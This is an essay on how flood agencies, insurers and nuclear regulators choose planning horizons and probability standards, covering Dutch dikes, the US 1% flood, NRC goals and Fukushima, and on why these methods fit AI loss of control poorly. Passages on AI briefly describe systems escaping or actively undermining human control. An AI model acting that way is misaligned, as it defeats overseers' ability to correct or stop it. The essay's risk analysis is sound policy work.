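# How institutions choose planning horizons for disasters, and where AI falls

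## Return periods, likelihood scales and planning horizons

Disaster planning means deciding which harmful events to prepare for and how much to spend on each. No institution can prepare for everything, so governments, insurers, engineers and armed forces adopt rules to choose among them. A flood agency may build for the water level that the sea has a 1% chance of reaching in any year. A civil emergencies office may instead list scenarios and check whether hospitals and power grids could cope with each. Every such rule involves a planning horizon, the number of years ahead that the institution considers when asking whether a disaster could happen.

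Many of these rules were first developed for hazards with long histories, such as floods and storms. Some governments and companies now apply similar rules to failures of artificial intelligence (AI), which have no such history. The easiest worked examples and much of the vocabulary come from hydrology, the study of water.

### From a yearly chance to a chance over many years

The annual exceedance probability is the chance that an event of a given size or larger happens in any one year. The return period is one divided by that probability. A flood with a 1% yearly chance has a return period of 100 years and is called a "100-year flood". A yearly chance of 0.2% gives a return period of 500 years.

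A return period is an average interval, but people often mistake it for a schedule. A town that has just had a 100-year flood still has a 1% chance of another the next year. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year" floods ranged from 4 to 28 years over 98 years of records, according to the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. Richard Vogel, a hydrologist at Tufts University, argues in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* that return periods give many people a false sense of security.

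Homeowners and planners usually care about a longer stretch than one year. Let p be the annual exceedance probability and n the number of years. The chance that the event stays away in any single year is 1 − p. If what happens in one year has no bearing on the next, the chance that it stays away for all n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one event:

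1 − (1 − p)^n

*Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the manual that US federal agencies use for flood estimates, includes the example of a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding and a 30-year mortgage. The chance of thirty years without a flood is 0.99^30, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood before the owner pays off the loan. Adding up thirty chances of 1% gives 30%, which is too high because it counts cases with more than one flood more than once. The same calculation applies to financial losses. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 200, and the chance of at least one loss that large or larger over ten years is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%.

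| Return period | Yearly chance | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

For any long return period, the chance of at least one event within that period is about 63%, the figure in the top right corner, so roughly one century in three has no 100-year flood.

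### Four choices inside a planning rule

The public often hears a planning rule as a single phrase, such as "the 100-year flood". Whoever set the rule had to decide how far ahead to look, how unlikely an event must be before the institution ignores it, how much harm makes an event worth planning for, and whether to use probabilities or a chosen list of scenarios.

Planning horizons vary widely. England and colleagues note that permanent buildings generally have design lives of 25 years or more, and they want owners to consider flood risk over a similar period. The UK government used a much shorter horizon for its 2019 national assessment. The public version covers the most significant risks that could occur in the next two years, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021.

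The likelihood floor is the probability below which an institution does not plan for an event. Officials who do not want to defend an exact figure can use a likelihood scale, which groups probabilities into bands, such as the five in the UK's National Risk Register. A floor or band means little without a time period. An event with a 5% chance of happening within one year has a return period of 20 years, while one with a 5% chance of happening within fifty years has a return period close to 1,000 years.

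A harm threshold is the smallest number of deaths or amount of damage that makes an event count as a catastrophe under a rule. Raising it makes a risk less likely to clear the likelihood floor, because larger events are usually rarer. For example, a chemical plant might have a 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills at least ten people, and a 0.01% yearly chance of one that kills at least a thousand. Suppose two agencies use these figures and both ignore anything under 0.1% a year. An agency with a threshold of ten deaths will plan for an accident at the plant, but one with a threshold of a thousand will not.

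Scenarios let planners avoid some of this arithmetic. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes the UK assessment as using "significant but plausible" versions of each risk to judge its impact. Planners can then estimate how many hospital beds a scenario would fill without first agreeing on its precise odds. But the word "plausible" still implies a likelihood floor, which outsiders will find harder to see or dispute than a numerical one.

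Changing the horizon alone can move an event in or out of a plan. Suppose a port authority plans for any event with at least a 5% chance of happening within its horizon, and a storm surge large enough to wreck the port has a return period of 500 years. Over ten years the chance of the surge is 2%, so the authority leaves it out. Over fifty years it is about 10%, so the authority plans for it. (Cal OES's *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's emergency services office, has the same two figures.) With a 5% threshold, a two-year horizon excludes everything rarer than a 40-year event, a ten-year horizon excludes everything rarer than a 195-year event, and a fifty-year horizon excludes everything rarer than a 975-year event.

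Regularly renewing a short-horizon plan would not solve the problem for this port. The authority could follow its rule correctly in five ten-year plans in a row and leave the surge out of each one, yet the chance of the surge happening at some point in those fifty years is still about 10%. Stating the floor as a yearly probability solves the problem, at least for a hazard whose yearly chance stays constant.

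### Estimating a return period from a record

The return period of a flood comes from measurements. Hydrologists take the highest flow at a river gauge in each year and rank these annual peaks from largest to smallest. In a record of n years, the estimated exceedance probability of the flood ranked i is

p_i = (i − a) / (n + 1 − 2a)

where a is an adjustment between 0 and 0.5 on which statistical practice varies. One of the worked examples in the federal manual is the Moose River at Victory, Vermont, with 68 annual peaks from 1947 to 2014. If a is 0, the largest of them has a probability of 1 in 69 and counts as a 69-year flood. If a is 0.5, the same flood becomes a 136-year flood. So even for the worst flood that anyone measured there, ranking gives only a rough answer, and for anything worse it gives none.

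To go further, hydrologists fit a mathematical curve to the record and read off the part that lies beyond the data. US agencies have used one family of curves, the log-Pearson Type III distribution, since 1967. The analyst takes the logarithm of every annual peak and computes the mean μ, the standard deviation σ (a measure of spread) and the skewness (a measure of lopsidedness). The logarithm of the flood with exceedance probability p is then

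X_p = μ + σK

where K depends on the skewness and on p. With no skewness, K is about 2.33 for the 100-year flood and 2.88 for the 500-year flood. England and colleagues are open about the element of convenience here: flood records do not fit any one known distribution, and choosing a reasonable one makes the problem tractable. Skewness is the weak point, because it shapes the far end of the curve and a few extreme years can swing it. Analysts therefore blend each river's own figure with one from the surrounding region.

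The resulting estimates are imprecise even for well-studied rivers. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is 90% confident that the 100-year flood is between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second, a difference of more than two feet in water height. England and colleagues consider records of fewer than ten years generally unreliable. For floods with less than about a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a given year, they generally want evidence from outside the gauge record, such as rainfall data, neighbouring rivers or traces of ancient floods in the ground.

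In June 1965, Plum Creek in Colorado reached 154,000 cubic feet per second, about 35 times the next largest peak in a gauge record of less than fifty years. From the gauge record alone, an analyst would rank this as roughly a 50-year flood, but geological and historical evidence suggests it may have been the largest in more than 900 years.

All these methods assume that the process that produced past events will go on producing future ones in the same way. England and colleagues explicitly treat annual peaks as a random sample from a process that does not change over time. When a city paves over its fields or the climate shifts, the old peaks no longer represent the river's current behavior. The standard procedures that England and colleagues describe do not cover rivers that reservoirs or changes in land use have appreciably altered. They call strong, unexplained trends over several decades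 "a seriously unresolved problem". Such trends are hard to interpret because a stable process can also drift for decades by chance.

A similar difficulty arises when the cause of floods changes. Where some floods come from snowmelt and others from rainstorms, hydrologists may fit a separate curve to each kind because they follow different patterns. A long record of snowmelt floods would be little help in estimating the flood risk from a first hurricane.

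If the yearly chance changes over time, the planner has to use a different (1 − p) for each year in the n-year formula and multiply them together. A flood risk that climbs evenly from 1% to 2% a year over a 30-year mortgage gives a 36% chance of at least one flood, compared with 26% if the risk stays at 1%. When a hazard is rising, the choice of horizon matters again, even for institutions that state their floor as a yearly figure. Suppose an agency ignores anything under 0.5% a year, and a hazard's yearly chance will rise from 0.1% today to 1% in ten years. The agency will leave the hazard out if it looks only two years ahead, but if it looks ten years ahead it will include the hazard and have several years to prepare.

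Researchers have tried to apply these methods to disasters far outside experience. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and similar catastrophes. Some researchers took the death tolls of smaller events, assumed that they follow a particular curve, and extended the curve to tolls higher than any on record. Others multiplied the chances of the steps that would lead to disaster. Two teams used the same simple model of this second kind to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Historical records also cannot include an event that would have left nobody alive to read them.

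Beard and colleagues also distinguish probability as a frequency, which comes from counting past events, from probability as a degree of belief, which a person holds for stated reasons and revises as evidence arrives. The probability of a 100-year flood is mostly a frequency, but for an event without precedent, people can usually offer only a degree of belief.

### Deep uncertainty and loss of control

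Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. The definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US research organisation RAND, also includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. RAND's analysts advise planners in this position to choose policies that do tolerably well across a wide range of futures, and that they can adjust as they learn more, instead of looking for the best policy for the likeliest future.

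A rule that sets a minimum likelihood works badly for risks whose likelihood is difficult to estimate, because someone has to supply a number before the rule can be applied. The easiest option is to neglect the risk. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the UK Parliament, Hilton drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and concluded that the national assessment did not sufficiently explore such risks.

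Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse, is the AI risk that raises this problem most sharply. Official definitions differ in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, uses the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both cases where AI systems actively undermine human control and cases where people passively hand it over. Judging by the wording that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar, counting cases where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they could later regain control.

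Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a common definition of loss of control, found none, and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and its economic damage falls below the threshold US officials use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. Choosing a degree works much like setting a harm threshold. An institution will find cases to study if it counts deviations, but it can have no past cases if it counts only strict loss of control.

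Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of the severe forms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to differing views of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Experts therefore disagree about how the system works as well as about the odds, which fits RAND's definition of deep uncertainty.

There is no long record of AI failures of this kind, because no AI system has yet escaped human control beyond recovery. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past technological upheavals and deadly accidents are too different to substitute for such a record. The process is also not stable. The length of time AI agents can work on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the failures of past systems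 are a poor sample of what later ones might do.

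## Flood defences in the Netherlands and the United States

The Netherlands and the United States both write flood probabilities into their rules. The Dutch started from a calculation that weighed the cost of dikes against the value of the land behind them. The Americans settled on the 100-year flood at a three-day seminar in Chicago, where nobody had time for an economic analysis.

### The 1953 flood and the Delta Commission

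On 1 February 1953 a North Sea storm broke Dutch dikes in 67 places. The flood killed more than 1,800 people, covered over 150,000 hectares and destroyed about 9,000 buildings. The mathematician David van Dantzig put the economic loss at 1.5 to 2 billion guilders in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). That was about a tenth of the country's yearly output, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*.

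Dutch engineers had long built each dike to withstand the highest known flood at that spot. In 1939 an engineer named Wemelsfelder plotted fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that the yearly chance of the water reaching a given height roughly halved with every extra 20 to 25 centimetres. The pattern showed no sign of a maximum. A dike of any height would therefore leave some chance of a flood, and van Dantzig conceded that the words "flood prevention" in his paper's title were a little misleading. The Dutch had to decide how large a chance to accept.

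Soon after the disaster the government appointed a committee of hydraulic engineers, the Delta Commission. It advised closing four of the six sea arms in the south-west. The other two led to the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp and had to stay open, so the dikes along them needed raising. In October 1953 the director of the hydraulic laboratory at Delft asked van Dantzig's institute in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, and the mathematicians had a provisional answer by December.

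### Van Dantzig's model

The model covers a single low-lying area inside a ring of dikes. Raising the dikes by X metres costs k per metre, plus a fixed sum to start the work. The area loses everything in it, worth V in total, if the sea rises above the dikes, and nothing otherwise.

Let p_0 be the yearly chance of a flood with the dikes at their present height. Raising them by X metres reduces that chance to p_0·e^(−αX), where α comes from the slope of Wemelsfelder's line. Multiplying by V gives the average damage per year. Because the risk recurs every year, van Dantzig asked how much money the country would have to set aside today, at an interest rate δ, for the interest to cover that average damage indefinitely. The answer is the yearly damage divided by δ. Leaving out the fixed sum, which does not affect the best height, the total cost is

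C(X) = kX + p_0·e^(−αX)·V / δ

Building costs rise with X while expected damage falls, and the total is lowest where a little more height costs exactly as much as it saves:

k = α·p_0·e^(−αX)·V / δ

The yearly chance of a flood after the work is p_0·e^(−αX). Solving for it gives the best flood probability:

p* = kδ / (αV)

Suppose that raising the dikes costs €500 million per metre, the interest rate is 4%, α is 3 per metre and the area holds €20 billion of property. Then kδ is €20 million, αV is €60 billion, and p* is 1 in 3,000 a year. If the present dikes leave a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, they need to be 1.13 metres higher, which would cost about €570 million. The present value of expected damage would fall from €5 billion to about €170 million. Raising the dikes one more metre would cost €500 million and prevent less than €160 million of damage.

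The target flood risk p* depends only on the price of protection, the interest rate, the slope of the frequency curve and the value at stake. The present risk p_0 affects how much work is needed to reach the target, but not the target itself. An area's safety standard should rise in strict proportion to the value at stake. For example, an area with €40 billion of property should have a standard of 1 in 6,000.

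Van Dantzig acknowledged that nobody knew these quantities well. Reliable tide records went back only to 1888, and the highest floods tended to lie above Wemelsfelder's line, which suggested that a different type of storm caused them. He estimated that the land was sinking relative to the sea by 0.7 metres a century, but called this rate very uncertain. National wealth was growing by perhaps 2% a year, which affects the answer in the same way as a lower interest rate. In the example above, this growth would cut the effective rate from 4% to 2% and halve the best flood probability. He also questioned why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment.

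Van Dantzig allowed for uncertainty by taking the highest reasonable values for the present risk, the property at stake and the sinking of the land, and the lowest reasonable values for the other constants. Together, these values called for dikes 6.73 metres high, compared with an existing height of about 4.25 metres. He thought this too pessimistic and considered roughly 6 metres safe enough. The constant α is the exponential rate at which flood probability falls per metre of dike height. With α at 3, the 73-centimetre difference between the two proposed heights changes the yearly chance of a flood about ninefold. The best dike height is much less sensitive to errors than flood probability is, which helps engineers choose a height. If the value of the property in the example were wrong by a factor of ten, the best height would change by only 77 centimetres.

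Deaths were harder to include. Van Dantzig considered looking at what the state paid to save lives elsewhere, for example by guarding railway crossings, but found that the sums varied enormously. Any figure that people would accept as a general norm would have added barely a centimetre to the height of the dikes, which he thought "unacceptable emotionally". In the end he proposed multiplying V by a more or less arbitrary factor to cover both deaths and the disruption after a flood. He wanted the responsible authorities to choose it, and warned that part of their decision "already hides itself behind the selection of these constants".

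### From the calculation to the law

According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the Delta Commission's analysis put the best flood probability for Central Holland, the richest and most populous area, at 8 in a million a year, or 1 in 125,000. The Commission instead recommended 1 in 10,000. PBL attributes the difference to the large uncertainties in the analysis, and to the Commission's view that dikes would have some strength to spare and that a real flood would not destroy everything. These reasons are sensible, but they made the standard more than twelve times as lenient, and later accounts often omit this adjustment. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, for instance, presents 1 in 10,000 as the direct result of the cost-benefit analysis. The Commission then used Central Holland as the reference for other areas, which received weaker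 standards.

Carel Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, argued that the statutory standards were based on an incomplete and incorrect way of weighing flood damage against investment in dikes. Van Dantzig's solution restores the same flood probability with every round of dike work. But in a growing economy the property behind the dike gains value, so expected losses rise if the probability stays the same. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam concluded that planners should instead keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range. If wealth grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, so the flood probability has to halve in that time to keep expected losses level.

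TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* points out that the model also considers only dike failures caused by water coming over the top. Dikes can also fail from below, when seeping water carries away the soil underneath, so a dike tall enough for a very rare flood can still give way in a fairly common one. Engineers who included this mechanism estimated the yearly chance of flooding at more than 1 in 100 for an area on the river Meuse with about 420,000 inhabitants.

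### The Dutch standards since 2017

The Dutch standards that took effect on 1 January 2017 address several of these problems. The old standards required each ring of dikes to withstand a water level with a yearly probability between 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 10,000, according to the trade site Dutch Water Sector. The new ones limit the probability that the defence fails from any cause. More than 200 sections of dike each have their own limit, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

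Dutch dike standards start from a limit on individual risk. According to the Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy*, nobody living behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of drowning in a flood each year. To turn this limit into a standard for a dike, engineers estimate the chance that a flood would kill a person at a given spot, allowing for evacuation. If that chance is 1 in 100, the dike must not fail more than once in 1,000 years on average, because 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

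The government then makes the standard stricter where a flood would cause great economic damage or many deaths. The economic criterion derives from van Dantzig's calculation. The criterion for deaths, known as group risk, concerns the chance that many people die in one event. A large city could meet the individual limit and still face an unacceptable chance of thousands of people dying at once.

The table combines the individual limit with van Dantzig's formula for three invented areas, using the dike costs from the earlier example and leaving out group risk.

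| Area | Property at risk | Share of people a flood would kill | Standard from cost-benefit | Standard from individual limit | Stricter of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland with villages | €1 billion | 1% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| City | €20 billion | 1% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| City that floods fast and deep | €20 billion | 10% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

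The villagers in the first row benefit most from the individual limit. A standard based only on costs and benefits would allow their dike to fail more than six times as often.

These figures remain the legal standard, now under the Environment Act, which absorbed the Water Act on 1 January 2024, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*. The 1 in 100,000 limit is a target for 2050, so some dikes do not yet have to meet it. The first national assessment of the main defences under the new standards began in 2017. Each regional water authority must repeat the assessment every twelve years and report to the minister, according to *Assessing safety* by HHNK, one of these authorities. The law also sets a limit value and a stricter signal value for each section, according to PreventionWeb's *Implementing new safety norms in the Netherlands*. The signal value gives the authority time to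 plan reinforcements before the dike falls below the limit.

### The 1% flood in the United States

In the 1950s and 1960s, American agencies planned for floods of different sizes. The US Geological Survey used the 50-year flood and hesitated to go further, because estimating the 100-year flood meant extrapolating beyond experience. The Soil Conservation Service used the 25-year flood in the countryside and the 100-year flood in towns. Connecticut used a flood five to seven times the size of the average annual flood.

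Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 to offer cover in communities that agreed to regulate building on their floodplains, but the law did not say which flood should define a floodplain. The housing department, HUD, asked the University of Chicago to bring together about fifty specialists that December. The ASFPM Foundation's *Reducing Flood Losses* (2004), a collection of papers for a forum of floodplain managers, includes accounts from several people who worked on the program. One working group spent a day and a half on the question and settled on the 100-year flood, which everyone could support. Richard Krimm, a former program official, describes it as a compromise between the 500-year flood and a 50-year flood or less. John Sheaffer recalls that the phrase had "a nice sound", although there were no data on 100-year floods.

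The choice was less arbitrary than Sheaffer's account suggests, since the Army Corps of Engineers and the Tennessee Valley Authority had already agreed on the same standard. But none of these bodies had compared the costs of different standards with the damage they would prevent. When local governments attacked the standard at a Senate hearing in 1973, the city of Savannah testified that floods had cost it only $10 million since 1900, while compliance would cost at least $100 million. Those losses may have understated the city's risk, because if the yearly risk was constant, there was a 48% chance that those 73 years contained no 100-year flood. The Senate committee called the standard reasonable.

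FEMA, the federal emergency agency that took over the program, reviewed the 1% flood standard in 1983, again without analysing costs and benefits. It received 105 comments, most of them favourable, and found no evidence to justify the expense of switching. The White House budget office agreed, partly because so many bodies already used the standard.

Dutch law specifies how reliable a dike must be, while the American standard, the 1% flood, is mostly used to map where building and insurance rules apply. But the United States also recognises levees that protect against the 1% flood, and for those levees the two countries' standards are comparable. With the dike costs from the earlier example, van Dantzig's formula gives 1% as the best standard for an area with about €670 million of property. That standard would be far too lax for a large city. After the 1993 Midwest floods, an interagency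 committee similarly recommended a much larger flood as the minimum standard for levees around urban areas.

Inside the line on the flood map, new homes must have their living space at or above the level of the 1% flood, and owners with federally regulated mortgages must buy flood insurance. Just outside it, the federal program requires neither, although some communities have stricter rules. A builder can therefore avoid both federal requirements by moving a short distance uphill. A house there with a 0.9% yearly chance of flooding has a 24% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage, compared with 26% for a house on the line. New development can also make floods worse. Rutherford Platt, a geographer who contributed to the 2004 collection, notes that paving over land can turn a 100-year flood into roughly a 20-year flood, which endangers everything built to the old level.

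The maps often lag behind such changes. *National Flood Insurance Program* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that some were outdated and most did not reflect the effects of climate change on flood risk. In October 2026, GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It* reported that 86% of high-risk properties had no flood insurance. The gap is widest in poorer inland communities that the maps miss, according to Insurance Business' *Flood insurance is vanishing where the water is rising fastest* (2026). GAO has recommended that Congress require insurance for more at-risk homes, according to Walton's *Federal Water Tap, October 5, 2026*.

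In 2015 President Obama created a stricter flood standard for federally funded construction projects. President Trump revoked it in 2017, President Biden restored it in 2021, and Trump rescinded it again on his first day back in office in January 2025. That March, FEMA (2025) stopped applying it and returned to the 1% flood for most projects and the 0.2% flood for critical ones such as hospitals and fire stations. The insurance maps and the duty to buy cover did not change.

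In 2024 HUD adopted its own version of the stricter standard, which favoured a "climate-informed science approach", a phrase quoted in Orrick's *HUD proposes rollback of 2024 floodplain standard* (2026). On 10 July 2026 HUD proposed to rescind most of it and return to the 1% floodplain. HUD expects this to save $4.5 million to $85 million a year in construction costs, according to Nixon Peabody's *HUD proposes rollback of 2024 floodplain rule* (2026). Van Dantzig's method would compare that saving with the extra flood damage over the lifetime of the buildings.

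The insurance program itself has a much shorter horizon. Congress has renewed it for short periods 35 times since late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*. The latest extension lasts until 11 December 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026).

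### What a derived standard needs

To derive a standard as van Dantzig did, planners need a frequency curve for the hazard, an estimate of the damage, and a way to relate the cost of protection to the reduction in risk.

For loss of control of an AI system, planners have only fragments of these. They cannot draw a frequency curve without a long record or a stable process, and they have no agreed measure of severity comparable to water height. They could estimate the damage from a contained failure, such as an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers for a week, from the cost of ordinary outages, but they have no such guide for the severe forms. Van Dantzig had the same difficulty with floods so large that the country could not recover. He drew a loss curve with a sudden jump at an unknown point and wrote that nothing more could be said about it. Protection is the most promising of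 the three, since developers know what a round of safety testing or a delayed release costs them, which gives something like k. But they have no measured figure for how much either one reduces the chance of losing control. Without that figure, the equivalent of α, nobody can turn the cost into a target. A government could still choose a limit directly, as the Dutch did with 1 in 100,000, but its inspectors would have no frequency curve to check whether a company met it.

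## Nuclear reactors and the Fukushima tsunami

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from past records, the way Dutch engineers did for high tides. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead looked at the risks people already bear and decided how much a nuclear plant could add to them. Engineers estimate a plant's risk from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and generators, which do have long records. Their estimate covers only the causes of failure they think to include. In 2008 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, received a calculation showing that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The company asked for further study, and three years later a wave of about that height wrecked three reactors.

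### The NRC's safety goals

American regulators at first picked a set of hypothetical accidents and made pessimistic assumptions about the consequences of each, without estimating how likely an accident was. A government study in 1975 introduced the first method for calculating a reactor's overall risk, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC's advisory committee urged it to adopt numerical safety goals. The NRC issued them in final form in 1986.

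Under the goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person living within a mile of a plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The commissioners thought this low enough that people living nearby would have no special concern. They added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. They chose the figure by judging what people would accept, without weighing costs as van Dantzig did.

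A later industry guideline expresses these goals as yearly chances of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The NRC's advisers considered it impractical to calculate such risks routinely for every plant, so the agency uses two working limits that are easier to check. Core damage should happen less than once in every 10,000 years that a reactor operates. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in every 100,000 years of operation.

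NRC staff chose the release limit to meet the goal for prompt deaths, much as Dutch engineers turn a limit on the risk of drowning into a standard for a dike. The limit is 1 in 100,000 per year, so if such a release would kill 1 in 20 of the people within a mile, their yearly risk is 1/100,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000, which equals the goal. The core damage limit was chosen less precisely. In 1981 an industry group argued for 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all reactors. A hundred reactors that only just met this limit would average one case of core damage per century, with a 33% chance of at least one in 40 years.

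The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It also set no goal for contaminated land. In 1997 its staff pointed out that Chernobyl had shown how much land contamination could matter, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because their tools for predicting contamination were too weak. After Fukushima the commissioners again decided against treating economic damage as equal to harm to health. A release that comes after everyone has evacuated therefore counts for little under the prompt-death goal, even if the worst harm to those people is the loss of their homes.

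### How a fault tree produces a number

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of smaller failures whose rates engineers know. It is a central tool of probabilistic risk assessment, which some researchers have tried to apply to AI.

Take an invented plant that needs electricity to cool its core. The outside supply fails about once in 20 years, a yearly chance of 0.05. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, and each is useless if its engine does not start (a 1% chance) or its cooling pump breaks (another 1%). Either fault is enough, so the analyst adds the two and gets about 2%. Both generators have to fail before the plant loses power, so here the analyst multiplies. If the crew then has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to cool the core some other way, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

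0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002

or 1 in 500,000. The analyst does the same for every other route to core damage, and compares the total with the limit of 1 in 10,000.

Multiplying the two generators' failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that both generators stand in the same basement, and that an earthquake and tsunami with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would cut the outside supply and flood them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Even if the crew still has only a 1 in 10 chance of failing, this adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is fifty times the risk from the first route and equals the NRC's whole allowance. An analyst who left out the tsunami would report 1 in 500,000, even though every number in the tree was correct.

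Estimates for real plants can also change a lot when they are recalculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, and later that it was only twice as likely. The NRC's advisers wrote in 1987 that such analyses were inevitably incomplete, and in 1990 the commissioners decided the results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

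### Design basis, and what lies beyond it

Regulators have traditionally licensed nuclear plants by specifying the events that a plant must withstand, such as an earthquake of a given strength or a flood of a given height. These events form the plant's design basis. For anything worse, the owner relies on "accident management", meaning the plans, training and spare equipment that might keep a bad situation from becoming a disaster.

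Japan left accident management to the power companies. The trade ministry originally wanted it to cover fires and earthquakes, but the programme that the companies completed in 2002 dealt only with internal causes such as broken equipment and human error. This account comes from *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, by the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. The committee suggested several reasons why the government did not regulate more strictly. One was a provisional estimate that each reactor had a 1 in a million chance of core damage per year, which implies a 0.2% chance of any core damage at 50 reactors over 40 years. Another was that the government had defended reactor permits in court by arguing that the existing rules were safe enough, so stricter rules would have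 looked like an admission that they were not.

### The warnings at Fukushima

Regulators licensed Fukushima Daiichi between 1966 and 1972 for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, based on waves from a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The plant's seawater cooling pumps stood on ground 4 metres above sea level, and the reactor buildings at 10 metres. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunami heights, which gave 5.7 metres for the site, and TEPCO raised the pumps.

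The society's method was based on tsunamis with reliable written records, which went back only 300 or 400 years. A tsunami that happens once every 1,000 years on average has a 67% chance of being absent from a 400-year record. The committee found that the engineers discussed the possibility of a higher wave but did not mention it in their published method. American plant designs allow for the worst natural events known or estimated to have happened in the last 10,000 years, according to the American Nuclear Society.

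In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench between Sanriku in the north and Boso near Tokyo, according to TEPCO's 2011 summary of its own investigation. This stretch includes the sea off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded such an earthquake.

A TEPCO team reported in 2007 that the Fukushima site had a 10% chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more within 50 years, according to *Lessons from Fukushima*, by the campaign group Greenpeace International. At that rate, a wave at roughly the limit of the plant's design would be expected about once every 475 years. To meet the NRC's limit for core damage, a plant would have to survive at least 95% of such waves.

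In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary worked out what the government's 2002 assessment would mean for the plant. It moved a model of the 1896 Sanriku earthquake south to the sea off Fukushima and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. (The committee's report gives only "more than 15 m"; the 15.7 figure appears in coverage of the court cases.) A second calculation used a model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 and gave more than 9 metres.

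| Basis for the height | Height at the plant | What it would flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 Chile tsunami (original permits) | 3.1 m | Nothing vital |
| Civil engineers' method, 2002 | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | Ground around the raised pumps |
| Jogan model, 2008 | More than 9 m | Seawater pumps |
| Government assessment, calculated 2008 | 15.7 m | Pumps, generators and reactor buildings |
| Flooding measured in 2011 | 14–15 m | Pumps, generators and reactor buildings |

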